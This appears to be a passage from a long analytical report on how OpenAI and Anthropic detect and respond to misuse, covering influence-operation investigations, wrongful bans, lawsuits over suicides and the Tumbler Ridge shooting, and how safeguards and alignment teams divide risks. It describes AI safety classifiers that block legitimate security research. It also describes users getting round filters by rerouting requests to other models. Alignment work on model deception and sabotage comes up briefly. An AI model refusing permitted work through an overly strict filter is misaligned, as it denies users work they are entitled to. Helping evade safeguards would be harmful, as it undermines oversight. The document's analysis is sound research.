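OpenAI does not publish a worldwide total for bans or appeals alongside its child safety figures, so nobody can compare its enforcement with Anthropic's 11.4 million bans. It does publish government requests for user data. In the first half of 2026 it received 146 for content, 620 for other records and 28 in emergencies.

OpenAI's most detailed enforcement data come from the reports that the DSA requires, which cover only the European Union. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that if OpenAI removes a piece of content and also closes the account, it counts two actions. OpenAI also files warnings under suspension of the service, so the suspension totals include people who never lost access.

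The European Commission designed a standard template to make companies' reports comparable. Its fields for official orders, user complaints and restrictions on the visibility of content make sense for a social network. Anthropic says in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that only some features of Claude.ai fall under the Act and that the template is "not always suitable" for such a service. The reported data do not cover the training that makes Claude refuse requests, although this training may prevent more harm than any of the measures they do cover.

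The law explains this kind of report better than the labs' hiring does. Any company with these features in Europe would have to describe its work in the terms a platform uses, even if none of its staff had ever worked at a platform. The law doesn't explain Anthropic's figures on bans and appeals, which are worldwide and not limited to some of its features in Europe.

Regulators may soon treat ChatGPT even more like a platform. The DSA requires audits of services that the Commission designates as very large, a category with a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. In April 2026 the Commission was assessing whether ChatGPT qualified, according to The News' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search feature alone. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a figure of 185.6 million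 for the six months to September 2026. Size alone may not determine whether ChatGPT is designated, because the Commission's spokesman said the Commission would have to consider language models case by case.

### How an investigation works

Closing one account does little to stop an organisation that can open another. Threat investigators therefore try to find everyone involved in an operation and learn how it works.

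An investigation starts with a lead, which at Anthropic comes from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners or public sources. Investigators then look for related accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes several ChatGPT accounts used to write comments defending a Russian man arrested in Argentina. Some of the comments cited an article that a Russian-speaking user had edited with ChatGPT the day before it appeared online. The accounts were part of the same campaign, though they were in countries as far apart as Pakistan and Uruguay.

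The next step is attribution, or working out who is responsible. In another of OpenAI's cases, users wrote emails inviting US officials and analysts to paid consultations, supposedly for a Hong Kong company. They hid their location with VPNs, but wrote prompts in the simplified characters used in mainland China and mostly worked during its business hours. OpenAI concluded that the accounts "likely" originated in China. This is a weaker claim than naming an agency, but investigators who see only a user's prompts and connection details often cannot go further.

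The lab then bans the accounts, shares technical details with other companies or governments, and may publish the case. The details might include website addresses and the names of fake accounts, which another company can search for on its own service.

### From Meta's reports to OpenAI's

Platforms had been publishing such cases for years. In a 2023 threat report, Meta linked Spamouflage, a large Chinese propaganda network, to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. It also released technical indicators so that others could look for the network.

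OpenAI adopted this practice in May 2024. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) credited years of detailed threat reporting by platforms and independent researchers with helping to make OpenAI's investigations possible. It said the company was publishing its findings "as other tech companies do". The report described five operations, including Spamouflage.

OpenAI's reports are close to Meta's in form. Each case concerns a network rather than a single piece of content, and OpenAI describes where the network came from, how it disguised itself, where it posted and how many people it reached. By 2026 OpenAI was organising most cases under "actor", "behavior", "completions" and "impact". Disinformation researchers already used "actor", "behavior" and "content", and OpenAI replaced "content" with "completions", its term for what a model writes.

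People running fake accounts used ChatGPT to fix code, translate their managers' instructions and write progress reports. OpenAI's investigators could therefore also learn about the office behind the accounts, which Meta usually couldn't see.

These reports also drew on work outside Meta. OpenAI thanked independent researchers, and it used the Breakout Scale to judge the impact of operations. Ben Nimmo devised the scale before he worked at Meta and later OpenAI.

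### Operation "No Bell"

In February 2026, OpenAI published a case that began with a tip from Meta. The tip led to a ChatGPT account, probably in Russia, whose user wrote articles and social media posts about African politics. The user mostly wrote prompts in English but sometimes pasted a manager's Russian-language instructions, including detailed comments on drafts. One article argued that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize. The user told ChatGPT that this was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team, so OpenAI called the operation "No Bell".

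Investigators searched online for the account's writing and found some of it on Facebook pages that posed as news outlets in countries including South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. Facebook shows the locations of some pages' administrators, and the locations for these pages included Russia and Ukraine. One page, "Kenya Watchtower", was originally called "Farmtown5", which suggested that the operators had acquired it from someone else.

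The longer articles appeared on African news websites, many of them under the name Dr Manuel Godsin. His biography mentioned a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but investigators could not find him in the university's library or in Norway's national research database. His photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. The user had asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and sometimes to leave out em-dashes, which readers might take as a sign of AI. On one Ghanaian site, somebody deleted the dashes from an article and left a garbled sentence.

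OpenAI banned the account, and Meta banned the Facebook pages.

OpenAI judged the operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A Category 2 operation is active on several platforms but has not reached real communities. A Category 3 operation has reached several communities on several platforms, and a Category 4 operation has been picked up by mainstream media. One of the "No Bell" Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers, and three newer ones had almost none. But real news sites had published the Godsin articles, so OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category 4.

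The scale measures how far a message travels from where it started, so an operation can score high without changing anyone's mind. OpenAI put "Fish Food", another Russian operation in the same report, at the top of Category 3 because no mainstream outlet had repeated its material. "No Bell" received a higher rating even though it may have reached far fewer people than "Fish Food", which supplied posts to Rybar, a network whose main Telegram channel had 1.4 million subscribers.

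"Fish Food" also let OpenAI compare the reach of tweets generated with a single prompt. The operator generated seven, and investigators found six of them on different X accounts. One had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. ChatGPT had written both, so the difference in views probably came from the size of the accounts' audiences. Banning the ChatGPT user did not remove those audiences.

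A refusal may not stop an operation either. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but later that month the user returned with a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it. OpenAI found traces of the campaign online, including YouTube videos with no more than four views. According to the user's report, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The campaign went ahead despite ChatGPT's refusal and failed for other reasons, so it would be wrong to count the refusal as having prevented it.

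Later cases also depended heavily on evidence from outside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute. Russian operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting it, but not the articles on its website. Investigators checked 36 of those articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author. This time OpenAI reported "AI activity" and "non-AI activity" under separate headings. It put the operation at the lower end of Category 3 and thought the institution the operators had built mattered more than the small audience it had reached.

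### Anthropic's investigators

Anthropic's threat reports draw more on cybersecurity practice than on Meta's. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers influence operations and fraud, but also hacking, surveillance, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation, in which someone trains a model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. The company gives groups code names such as GTG-20006, much as security companies number the hackers they track, and publishes technical traces that defenders can search for.

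GTG-20006 was a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Its operators used AI to check whether security products had detected their malware and to rebuild it if they had. Anthropic's attribution matched public reporting that linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, the security industry's existing name for a group of Russian hackers.

Another case shows why investigators can't assume that an account's owner is the culprit. Criminals connected with the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's keys to an AI service and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations through the company's account.

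Anthropic tries to measure "uplift", meaning how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it. It considers the speed, scale and depth of an attack. Uplift comes closer to measuring harm than a count of banned accounts, but it requires an estimate of what the attacker would have done without Claude, which nobody can observe.

Labs may also learn of an influence operation earlier than a social network can. In a news report carried by WDBO, Anthropic says that platforms can detect an operation once its posts are circulating, but "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built". Early detection gives investigators a chance to warn others before the campaign starts, but its benefit is harder to prove because an operation that never begins has no audience to measure.

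Published cases are a poor guide to ordinary misuse. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity it found. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers a larger group, comparing what 832 accounts did with a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques. The accounts were banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They were only some of the accounts banned, but 832 is so small a share of the millions of bans that few bans probably involve this much study.

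### Security researchers and wrongful bans

Platforms have long closed accounts by mistake and given the account holders little explanation. In the autumn of 2026, people who reverse-engineered software and devices complained that AI labs were doing the same.

The tool Reverse Engineer Anything directs an AI agent to extract and study a device's software, so that an owner can revive an abandoned gadget or remove advertising from a television. Koebler (2026) reported in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that Claude had started refusing such work and that OpenAI had warned, restricted or banned people who used Codex, its programming agent, for it. One user who had been studying Samsung televisions lost an OpenAI account for "cyber abuse".

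In VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), the Samsung user said that the ban had cost about $500 and that they had never used the account to look for security flaws to exploit. Another user reported losing a four-year-old account, and a third reported getting a warning after asking Codex to review the security of their own code. These descriptions come from the users themselves, and OpenAI has not said how many people it banned or whether it will restore their access.

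OpenAI's reply came in an X post by one of its engineers, Tarun Gogineni, who said that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and that a fix was coming. His explanation is plausible because taking apart a program to repair it involves many of the same steps as taking it apart to attack it, so a classifier may not be able to distinguish the two. But that doesn't justify closing an account because of a flag alone.

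Koebler suspects another motive, that large AI companies are protecting other large companies from customers who want control of their devices. The evidence for this is thin. Matt Brown, a security researcher who analyses devices, told Koebler's outlet, 404 Media, that every such block he had seen was in the "cyber" category. He thinks labs, under pressure not to help criminal hackers, set their filters too strictly. Koebler also mentions the closure of Decomp.wtf, a tool for reverse engineering games, but its author said the reason was objections from other enthusiasts, not pressure from an AI company.

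Anthropic's users complained mostly about blocked answers rather than bans. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude to look for security problems in a product he was responsible for. Claude found one and fixed it with a single line, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected to the conditions of Anthropic's exemption scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. Applicants must wait several business days, show an identity document and give up any special limits on how long Anthropic keeps their data, and Anthropic may still turn them down.

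Anthropic's rules are more permissive than its classifiers. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* that the usage policy in force since November 12 explicitly allows security research on systems the user owns or operates, and that a real-time block does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule. This protects a researcher's record, but the block still stops the work.

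The engineer argues that such checks are pointless because criminals can use models without safeguards. Anthropic's own cases weaken this argument, since spies and extortionists kept using Claude when they could have used other models. But the checks do harm legitimate users, and verifying identities only shifts that harm to those willing to hand over a passport and wait. A lab could reduce the harm from mistaken bans more directly by telling users which activity led to the decision and having someone with security expertise review the appeal. More detailed explanations would also help some attackers learn what to avoid, so labs have reason to limit technical detail, but not to withhold the rule that the user supposedly broke.

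Outside review is another option, and Appel recommends that AI companies learn from platforms' experience with independent oversight boards, access for researchers and audits. In Europe, the DSA already provides for internal complaints and out-of-court settlement of some disputes. These remedies can help only people who contest a decision, and a lab's overturn rate doesn't count users who switch to another model instead of appealing. The engineer whom Claude blocked finished the job with GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, and Brown is buying hardware to run models himself.

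## How incidents set the priorities of misuse teams

A safeguards team cannot investigate everything its classifiers flag, so someone has to decide which harms to assign staff to. At social media companies, that decision often followed a public crisis. For example, Vykhrest (2025) recalls in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* that platforms carried Islamic State propaganda for years before the industry set up a forum to share hashes of it.

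Trust and safety work on a harm tends to develop in the same order. The harm appears, and journalists, courts or politicians take it up. The company writes a rule, because moderators can enforce only what someone has defined. Engineers build a detector, because nobody can search millions of posts by hand. To check whether the detector works, managers adopt a metric, such as the number of videos removed before anyone reported them. Someone then has to answer for that figure every quarter, which keeps staff working on the problem long after journalists have stopped covering it.

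A team is incident-driven if it sets its priorities in response to harms that have already occurred or become public. The best-documented cases at AI labs come from OpenAI, which has the most users and has faced the most prominent lawsuits, so these cases may not be typical of its competitors.

### What OpenAI expected from GPT-3 and what it found

When OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 in 2020, it was most worried about propaganda. Its staff had studied malicious uses of AI since 2018 and focused particularly on influence operations. They designed the company's guidelines and detection systems around the risks they expected, such as misleading political content and malware written with the programming model Codex.

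By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3 for a variety of purposes. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives two examples, spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not anticipated such uses or not expected them to be so common. It was slow to deal with some of them because it had no clear policy on them.

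One of OpenAI's early safeguards limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once, because earlier influence operations had paid people to write long misleading articles. The company then let some customers generate longer text in a pilot, and found that the limits had little effect on how often customers broke the rules. It came to think that short posts might be the greater risk, because they can make misleading material look popular.

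Academic tests had not prepared OpenAI for this either. Some covered one narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, and others used multiple-choice questions, which show little about what a model writes when someone asks it for a story. OpenAI built its own classifiers and measures instead.

The post does not break down the hundreds of actors by type, so it is unclear how rare propagandists were. OpenAI may also have missed some of them, because covert operators try to look like ordinary customers and are harder to spot than spammers, who repeat the same sales pitch. By May 2024 OpenAI had found five influence operations among its users, so its original fear looks premature rather than mistaken.

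OpenAI learned most of this from its own traffic, without pressure from the press or the courts. It did not learn the habit from a platform veteran either. The post's eight authors came mostly from policy and research, and included Miles Brundage, Steven Adler and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The post does not name Dave Willner, who had become head of trust and safety only the month before. Any company that can inspect its customers' requests will probably revise its priorities in this way, whoever it hires.

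### AI Dungeon

The post also leaves out the best-known misuse case of those two years. AI Dungeon, a text role-playing game made by Latitude, used GPT-3 to continue stories that players began. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, the company says it learned in early 2021 that players were publishing stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children, and that it then approached OpenAI, its only supplier of language models at the time.

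Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI, recalls that his team discovered the problem. His essay, published in DT Next as *Moral hazard*, describes sexual fantasies involving children and violent abductions. One analysis found sexual material in more than 30% of players' conversations. Players started some of these scenes and the model started others, so even this early case was not purely misuse.

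OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit the material and warned Latitude, which added a filter. According to a 2021 press report in the AI Incident Database, Latitude had already been banning players it caught generating sexual content about children. The filter affected many more people. A player who went by Mimi and claimed to have written more than a million words with the game understood why Latitude would police published stories but thought it had gone too far.

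Latitude then got around OpenAI's filter by sending any request that triggered it to Latitude's own models, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*. Players could carry on under Latitude's narrower rules, though the replies were slower. OpenAI's models no longer wrote the blocked scenes, but a different model could still write the ones Latitude allowed.

In this case the rule and the detector both came before most of the publicity, which was largely about the filter. OpenAI published its first content guidelines in November 2021, and by the next March it had a classifier for erotic content. The episode made priorities of both sexual content involving minors and erotica more generally. OpenAI still bans anything that sexualises minors, which hardly anyone will defend, but it no longer has a general ban on erotica for adults, which has paying customers.

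### Lawsuits over teenage suicides

In August 2025 Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide that April. According to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people...”*, the suit alleges that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions and discouraged him from asking his family for help. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened.

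If that number is right, OpenAI already had much of what an incident normally produces. Its usage policy covered self-harm, which had also been a category in its moderation classifier since 2022. But it lacked an adequate response to a flag. A New York Times investigation, republished by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, found a similar gap among the company's investigators, who were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation but not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

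Those three priorities closely match what platforms had investigated for years, which is some of the better evidence that inherited habits influenced what OpenAI noticed. But OpenAI had its own legal reason to deal with child exploitation, and its researchers had been worrying about influence operations before it had any customers. Inherited habits may better explain why distress was missing from the list than why those three priorities were included.

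Lack of foresight doesn't fully explain the gap. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher who co-wrote the 2022 post, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks. According to Gizmodo, she added that some harm to users had been foreseeable. There was also a public warning in 2024, when a parent sued Character Technologies, the developer of the chatbot Character.AI, over the death of a 14-year-old boy. OpenAI introduced parental controls only after it was sued itself.

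The same week, OpenAI published a post on its handling of mental health crises and acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In September 2025 it launched parental controls, which let parents link their account to a teenager's and adjust the teenager's settings, but not read the conversations. If automated systems and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents by email, text message or phone alert.

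Parental controls protect only teenagers whose families set them up, so OpenAI also announced a system that estimates whether a user is under 18. It began introducing the system widely in January 2026. The system uses signals such as account age and the times of day when someone is active, and applies stricter settings to likely minors. Adults mistaken for minors can prove their age.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Vaswani, in *OpenAI Data Shows 560,000 ChatGPT Users Flag Signs of Psychosis Every Week*, converts the first figure into about 560,000 people. On the same user base, the second would be about 1.2 million. These are estimates of signs in text, not diagnoses, and because the signs are so rare, small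 errors in detecting them can change the estimates a lot. But the estimates resemble the prevalence figures that Meta publishes, and they are a better guide to the size of the problem than a count of lawsuits.

OpenAI also changed its testing. Its post *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health, where the company had admitted its safeguards were weak. The post also reports that a California court had combined some of the cases into a single proceeding and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. OpenAI called families' use of parental controls "encouraging" but gave no figures, and the post doesn't show whether the controls prevent suicides.

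OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death. According to PolitiFact, it argued in its legal defence that he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken its terms of use, which prohibit using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm. Seven more parties sued the company in November 2025 over suicides and other mental health emergencies.

Official pressure has helped keep the subject on the agenda. In June 2026 several US states subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of its users, PBS reported. That month two members of Congress, Foushee and Thompson (2026), wrote to OpenAI and Google DeepMind about reports linking ChatGPT and Gemini to suicides and shootings.

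### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself.

In a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy said that an automated system had detected the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". After her name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second account, despite a system meant to catch banned users who return. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after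 the shooting (MCAC, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*).

Reports differ on who made the decision in June 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the police. Fortune (2026) summarises that report as saying the group decided against it. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes the decision to management. OpenAI has said that it considered alerting the authorities.

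The lawsuits make more serious claims. Victims and relatives filed seven in April 2026, and 30 more plaintiffs joined in September, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia sued later that month, seeking to recover its costs and a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) notes that the province relied on whistleblowers and the Journal's reporting. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) cover the main disputes.

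| Allegation by the plaintiffs or their lawyer | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| The safety team recommended going to the police, and company leaders vetoed this | The account did not meet the threshold for a referral |
| The decision was in the hands of Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer | Lehane was not involved, and the investigators do not report to him |
| The company put its reputation ahead of the danger to life | It is untrue that the people who make these decisions do not prioritise safety |
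| ChatGPT helped to plan the attack | By OpenAI's count, the chatbot turned down over 1,800 of her prompts and suggested professional help over 500 times |

OpenAI's answer does not settle the first allegation, because safety staff could have recommended a referral even though the case fell short of the formal threshold, and leaders could have rejected their advice for that reason.

The 1,800 refusals also support both sides' arguments. They suggest that the model often followed its training, but account reviews are supposed to find users who receive so many refusals. To rebut a claim that autumn 2025 updates made violent content easier to get, OpenAI cites her complaint that she disliked the newer versions. If she made that complaint, she was still using ChatGPT months after the ban. A federal judge has refused to keep her conversations sealed, according to The News International's *OpenAI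 ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026), so outsiders should be able to check more of these claims.

Sam Altman publicly apologised for OpenAI's failure to alert the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". In court, OpenAI denies that it had a legal duty to alert the police. In September it asked for the suits to be dismissed (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*), and it filed again on December 7. Since the *Tarasoff* case in the 1970s, California's courts have recognised that psychotherapists have a special duty when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI argues that it has no such duty. The apology does not contradict this defence, because a company can regret a decision that the law allowed it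 to make.

### Did the shooting change the referral rules?

OpenAI has loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to treat the risk as imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account under the new criteria.

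The shooting may not have caused this change, because the letter, written only 16 days after the attack, dates the work with experts to "several months" earlier. Global News asked exactly when the new criteria took effect and did not get an answer. OpenAI had been under pressure since the Raine lawsuit. Heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* reported that, in the post OpenAI published then, the company disclosed that it reviewed the conversations of users who intended to harm others. The suicide cases may therefore have influenced the rules on violence more than the shooting did, though the dates alone cannot prove it.

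The shooting did lead OpenAI to promise other changes, including direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on the thresholds in its automated systems. According to The Logic, the Canadian government had threatened to impose its own changes if OpenAI did not act quickly. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, also said the company would apply its new standards to past cases. In BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, an OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm this.

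One company's promise leaves the legal question open. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, argues that restricting access to AI services would not settle what companies must do when they detect alarming behaviour by a user of any age. Responses to a crisis often have this weakness. Restricting access is visible and easy to explain, but in this case the company had already found and banned the account, and the hard decision was whether to tell anyone.

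OpenAI also does not yet publish how many users it refers to the police over violence. O'Leary's letter promised work on transparency about reports to the police, but the figures on OpenAI's transparency page for the first half of 2026 cover child safety reports and government requests for data, not these referrals. The number matters because looser criteria will also catch more innocent people. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If only one in a million met the new criteria each week, OpenAI would report about 900 people to the police every week, and some would be novelists or people venting their anger.

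British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and the company has challenged the order in court, according to The Brandon Sun's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### Protections that came before an attack

Misuse teams sometimes act before harm occurs, and the main example is their protections against biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced the strongest of these before anyone was known to have carried out a biological or chemical attack with a model's help.

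Both companies use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a lab commits in advance to stronger protections. Anthropic published its first policy of this kind in 2023. A model crosses the relevant threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It then requires a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3.

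Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution, because its tests could not settle whether the model had crossed the threshold that requires them. For earlier models, the tests had clearly ruled this out. The protections included classifiers for weapons-related conversations and tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

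OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework and turned on the corresponding safeguards, although it did not have definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

In these cases a test result prompted the labs to act, as a lawsuit or a news story had in the others. Labs have a fairly obvious reason not to wait for an engineered epidemic before working to prevent one. But past incidents outside AI also influenced the thresholds. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001. Without those attacks, it would have been harder to persuade people that small groups and individuals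 might try to use chemical or biological weapons.

The counterexample also covers a narrow range of harms. When the Raines sued, neither company had a comparable threshold for how a chatbot might affect a suicidal user. The labs had also written their own thresholds and could revise them, a control OpenAI did not have over the Raines' complaint.

### The case for and against learning from incidents

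The best argument for learning from incidents is that people are poor at guessing how others will misuse a new product. In 2020, OpenAI's well-informed experts still prepared for long propaganda articles while customers were advertising dubious medicines. If the company had stuck to its original priorities, it would have spent more effort on length limits that did little good. Real cases also supply examples for classifiers and reveal problems that tests miss, such as safeguards that weaken over a long conversation.

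Incidents can also speed up safety work. OpenAI launched parental controls the month after the Raine suit. It may have been working on them already, but a lawsuit makes it much harder for managers to postpone such a feature in favour of something more profitable.

The obvious objection to letting incidents set priorities is that somebody has to be hurt first. Vykhrest, who has worked on safety at TikTok, argues that adding safety after launch costs far more and works less well than building it in. She gives no figures, but AI Dungeon is a decent example. By the time OpenAI and Latitude tightened their rules, players had formed habits and written a great deal under the old ones, and the filter angered people who had done nothing wrong. Vykhrest also thinks that rules written in a crisis tend to be blunt, and cites NetzDG, a German law on illegal online content.

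Visible harms may also draw attention away from unseen ones. A harm becomes an incident more easily if it has an identifiable victim, a record and someone willing to pursue it. The Raine case had all three. If a chatbot gave a million people slightly bad advice about their medicines, the total harm could be large, but few of them would connect their illness with the chatbot, and no single case would interest a lawyer.

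The work of OpenAI's investigators gives some support to this worry, because they were looking for familiar kinds of abuse while many users were in distress. But it doesn't prove crowding out, since the company might have overlooked the distress even with twice as many investigators. To tell, outsiders would need to know how OpenAI assigned its staff and what it would have done with them otherwise, which the company does not publish.

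Defenders of the incident-driven approach can reply that a lab does not have to wait for a newspaper to report a harm. OpenAI found the medical spam in its own traffic. It could also check random samples of conversations for unreported harms, much as the Oversight Board wanted Meta to audit removals that nobody had appealed. The October 2025 estimates of distress show that a lab can measure a problem across its whole user base, although OpenAI published them only after the Raine suit. Vykhrest accepts part of this argument. She expects every widely used technology to cause unintended harms and wants companies to be ready to detect them quickly.

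More monitoring would not have been enough in the suicide cases, though, if Krueger is right that people at OpenAI had seen some of the harm coming. The company had to respond to a lawsuit, but it did not have to act on their warnings. A capability threshold is meant to make a warning more binding by committing the lab to a response before it knows the test result. OpenAI could try the same with its simulated conversations about mental health, by deciding in advance how poor a model's results must be for the company to delay its release.

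## Which risks safeguards teams and alignment teams take up, and why

OpenAI hires people to work against two kinds of adversary, people who misuse its products and misalignment in its own models. Its *Technical Abuse Investigator* job notice describes a role finding and stopping people who misuse its products, in areas such as fraud, terrorism and child exploitation. *Researcher, Misalignment Research* describes a role attacking OpenAI's own models and safety measures. The misalignment team treats misalignment as "an evolving adversary" and makes its tests harder until something fails.

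Anthropic divides the work similarly. The table compares safeguards and alignment teams at both companies, based on recent job postings, team pages and publications.

| | Safeguards and investigations teams | Alignment teams |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A person or organisation that misuses the model | The model's own harmful tendencies |
| What staff examine | Conversations, accounts and groups of linked accounts | A model, often in a situation designed to make it fail |
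| Evidence | Logs, account activity, tips and public sources | Experiments, test results and arguments from how the model was trained |
| Time horizon | From tonight's emergency to the next few launches | From the current training run to models that do not exist yet |
| Measure of success | Abuse stopped, few false alarms, quick responses | Failures found before they cause harm, safety methods that survive attack |
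| Typical subjects | Child exploitation, fraud, violence, influence operations, weapons | Deception, sabotage, power-seeking, supervision of very capable models |

The companies wrote many of these descriptions to attract applicants, so the descriptions are better evidence of what each team is for than of what its staff do each day.

Safeguards and alignment teams differ most in the evidence available to them. An abuse investigator can connect an account to a fraud, close it and watch for the fraudster's return. A lab that wants to rule out misalignment has to argue that something is absent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case that the company's models are unlikely to commit sabotage with what the company expected before testing, based on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty researchers have had in producing a subtly misaligned model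 on purpose. It then adds the results of pre-release tests and concludes that Anthropic found no dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, only limited misalignment in particular contexts. Such an argument can be reasonable and still be wrong, because a test covers only the situations its designers thought of.

The teams' time horizons overlap more than their reputations suggest. Anthropic's Safeguards team "focuses on present day and near future harms", its new leader wrote in a 2025 hiring post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. OpenAI's abuse investigators take turns on call outside working hours, while its misalignment researchers try to understand risks "far in advance of when they can pose harm". But OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* describes projects that typically run for three to six months and a team that builds monitoring systems the company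 already uses. OpenAI's general alignment team concentrates on risks that it can quantify, according to *Researcher, Alignment*.

Success is easier to measure in misuse work than in alignment work. Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* prepares classifiers for each new model and has to limit false alarms, delays and computing costs. An investigator at OpenAI is partly responsible for building tools that help colleagues handle more cases. Misalignment researchers demonstrate how a model could go wrong, turn the demonstrations into repeatable tests, and publish papers they hope will change safety strategy. When their tests find nothing, it may be because the model is safe or because the tests are poor.

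Four explanations of this division are plausible. Safeguards teams may have inherited their priorities from platforms, the law may have required some of their work, or they may take up whatever harms are easiest to see. Alignment teams may have kept the questions their founders brought from research. All four can be partly true, so the most useful cases are those where they predict different things.

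### Inherited staff and habits

If platform staff and their habits explain how risks are divided between the two kinds of team, safeguards teams should concentrate on harms that social media platforms had already faced and neglect others. This pattern should also appear only after the platform staff arrive.

Child safety work at AI labs closely matches trust and safety work at social media companies. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026) still gave the department as "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)" in July 2026, well over a year after the company started using the name Safeguards. Applicants needed experience in trust and safety, content moderation or policy enforcement, with direct exposure to child protection. The analyst manages the queue of flagged content, trains outside reviewers, checks their work and writes decision trees to keep their rulings consistent.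 Most of this would be familiar to a Facebook moderator. OpenAI's *Technical Intelligence Analyst* describes a job on a team that aims for "a safe online ecosystem", which sounds more like the goal of a social network than of a chatbot company.

OpenAI, however, was already changing its rules in response to AI Dungeon in 2021, before it had a head of trust and safety. Platform staff therefore cannot have introduced the company's habit of learning from incidents, though they may have strengthened it.

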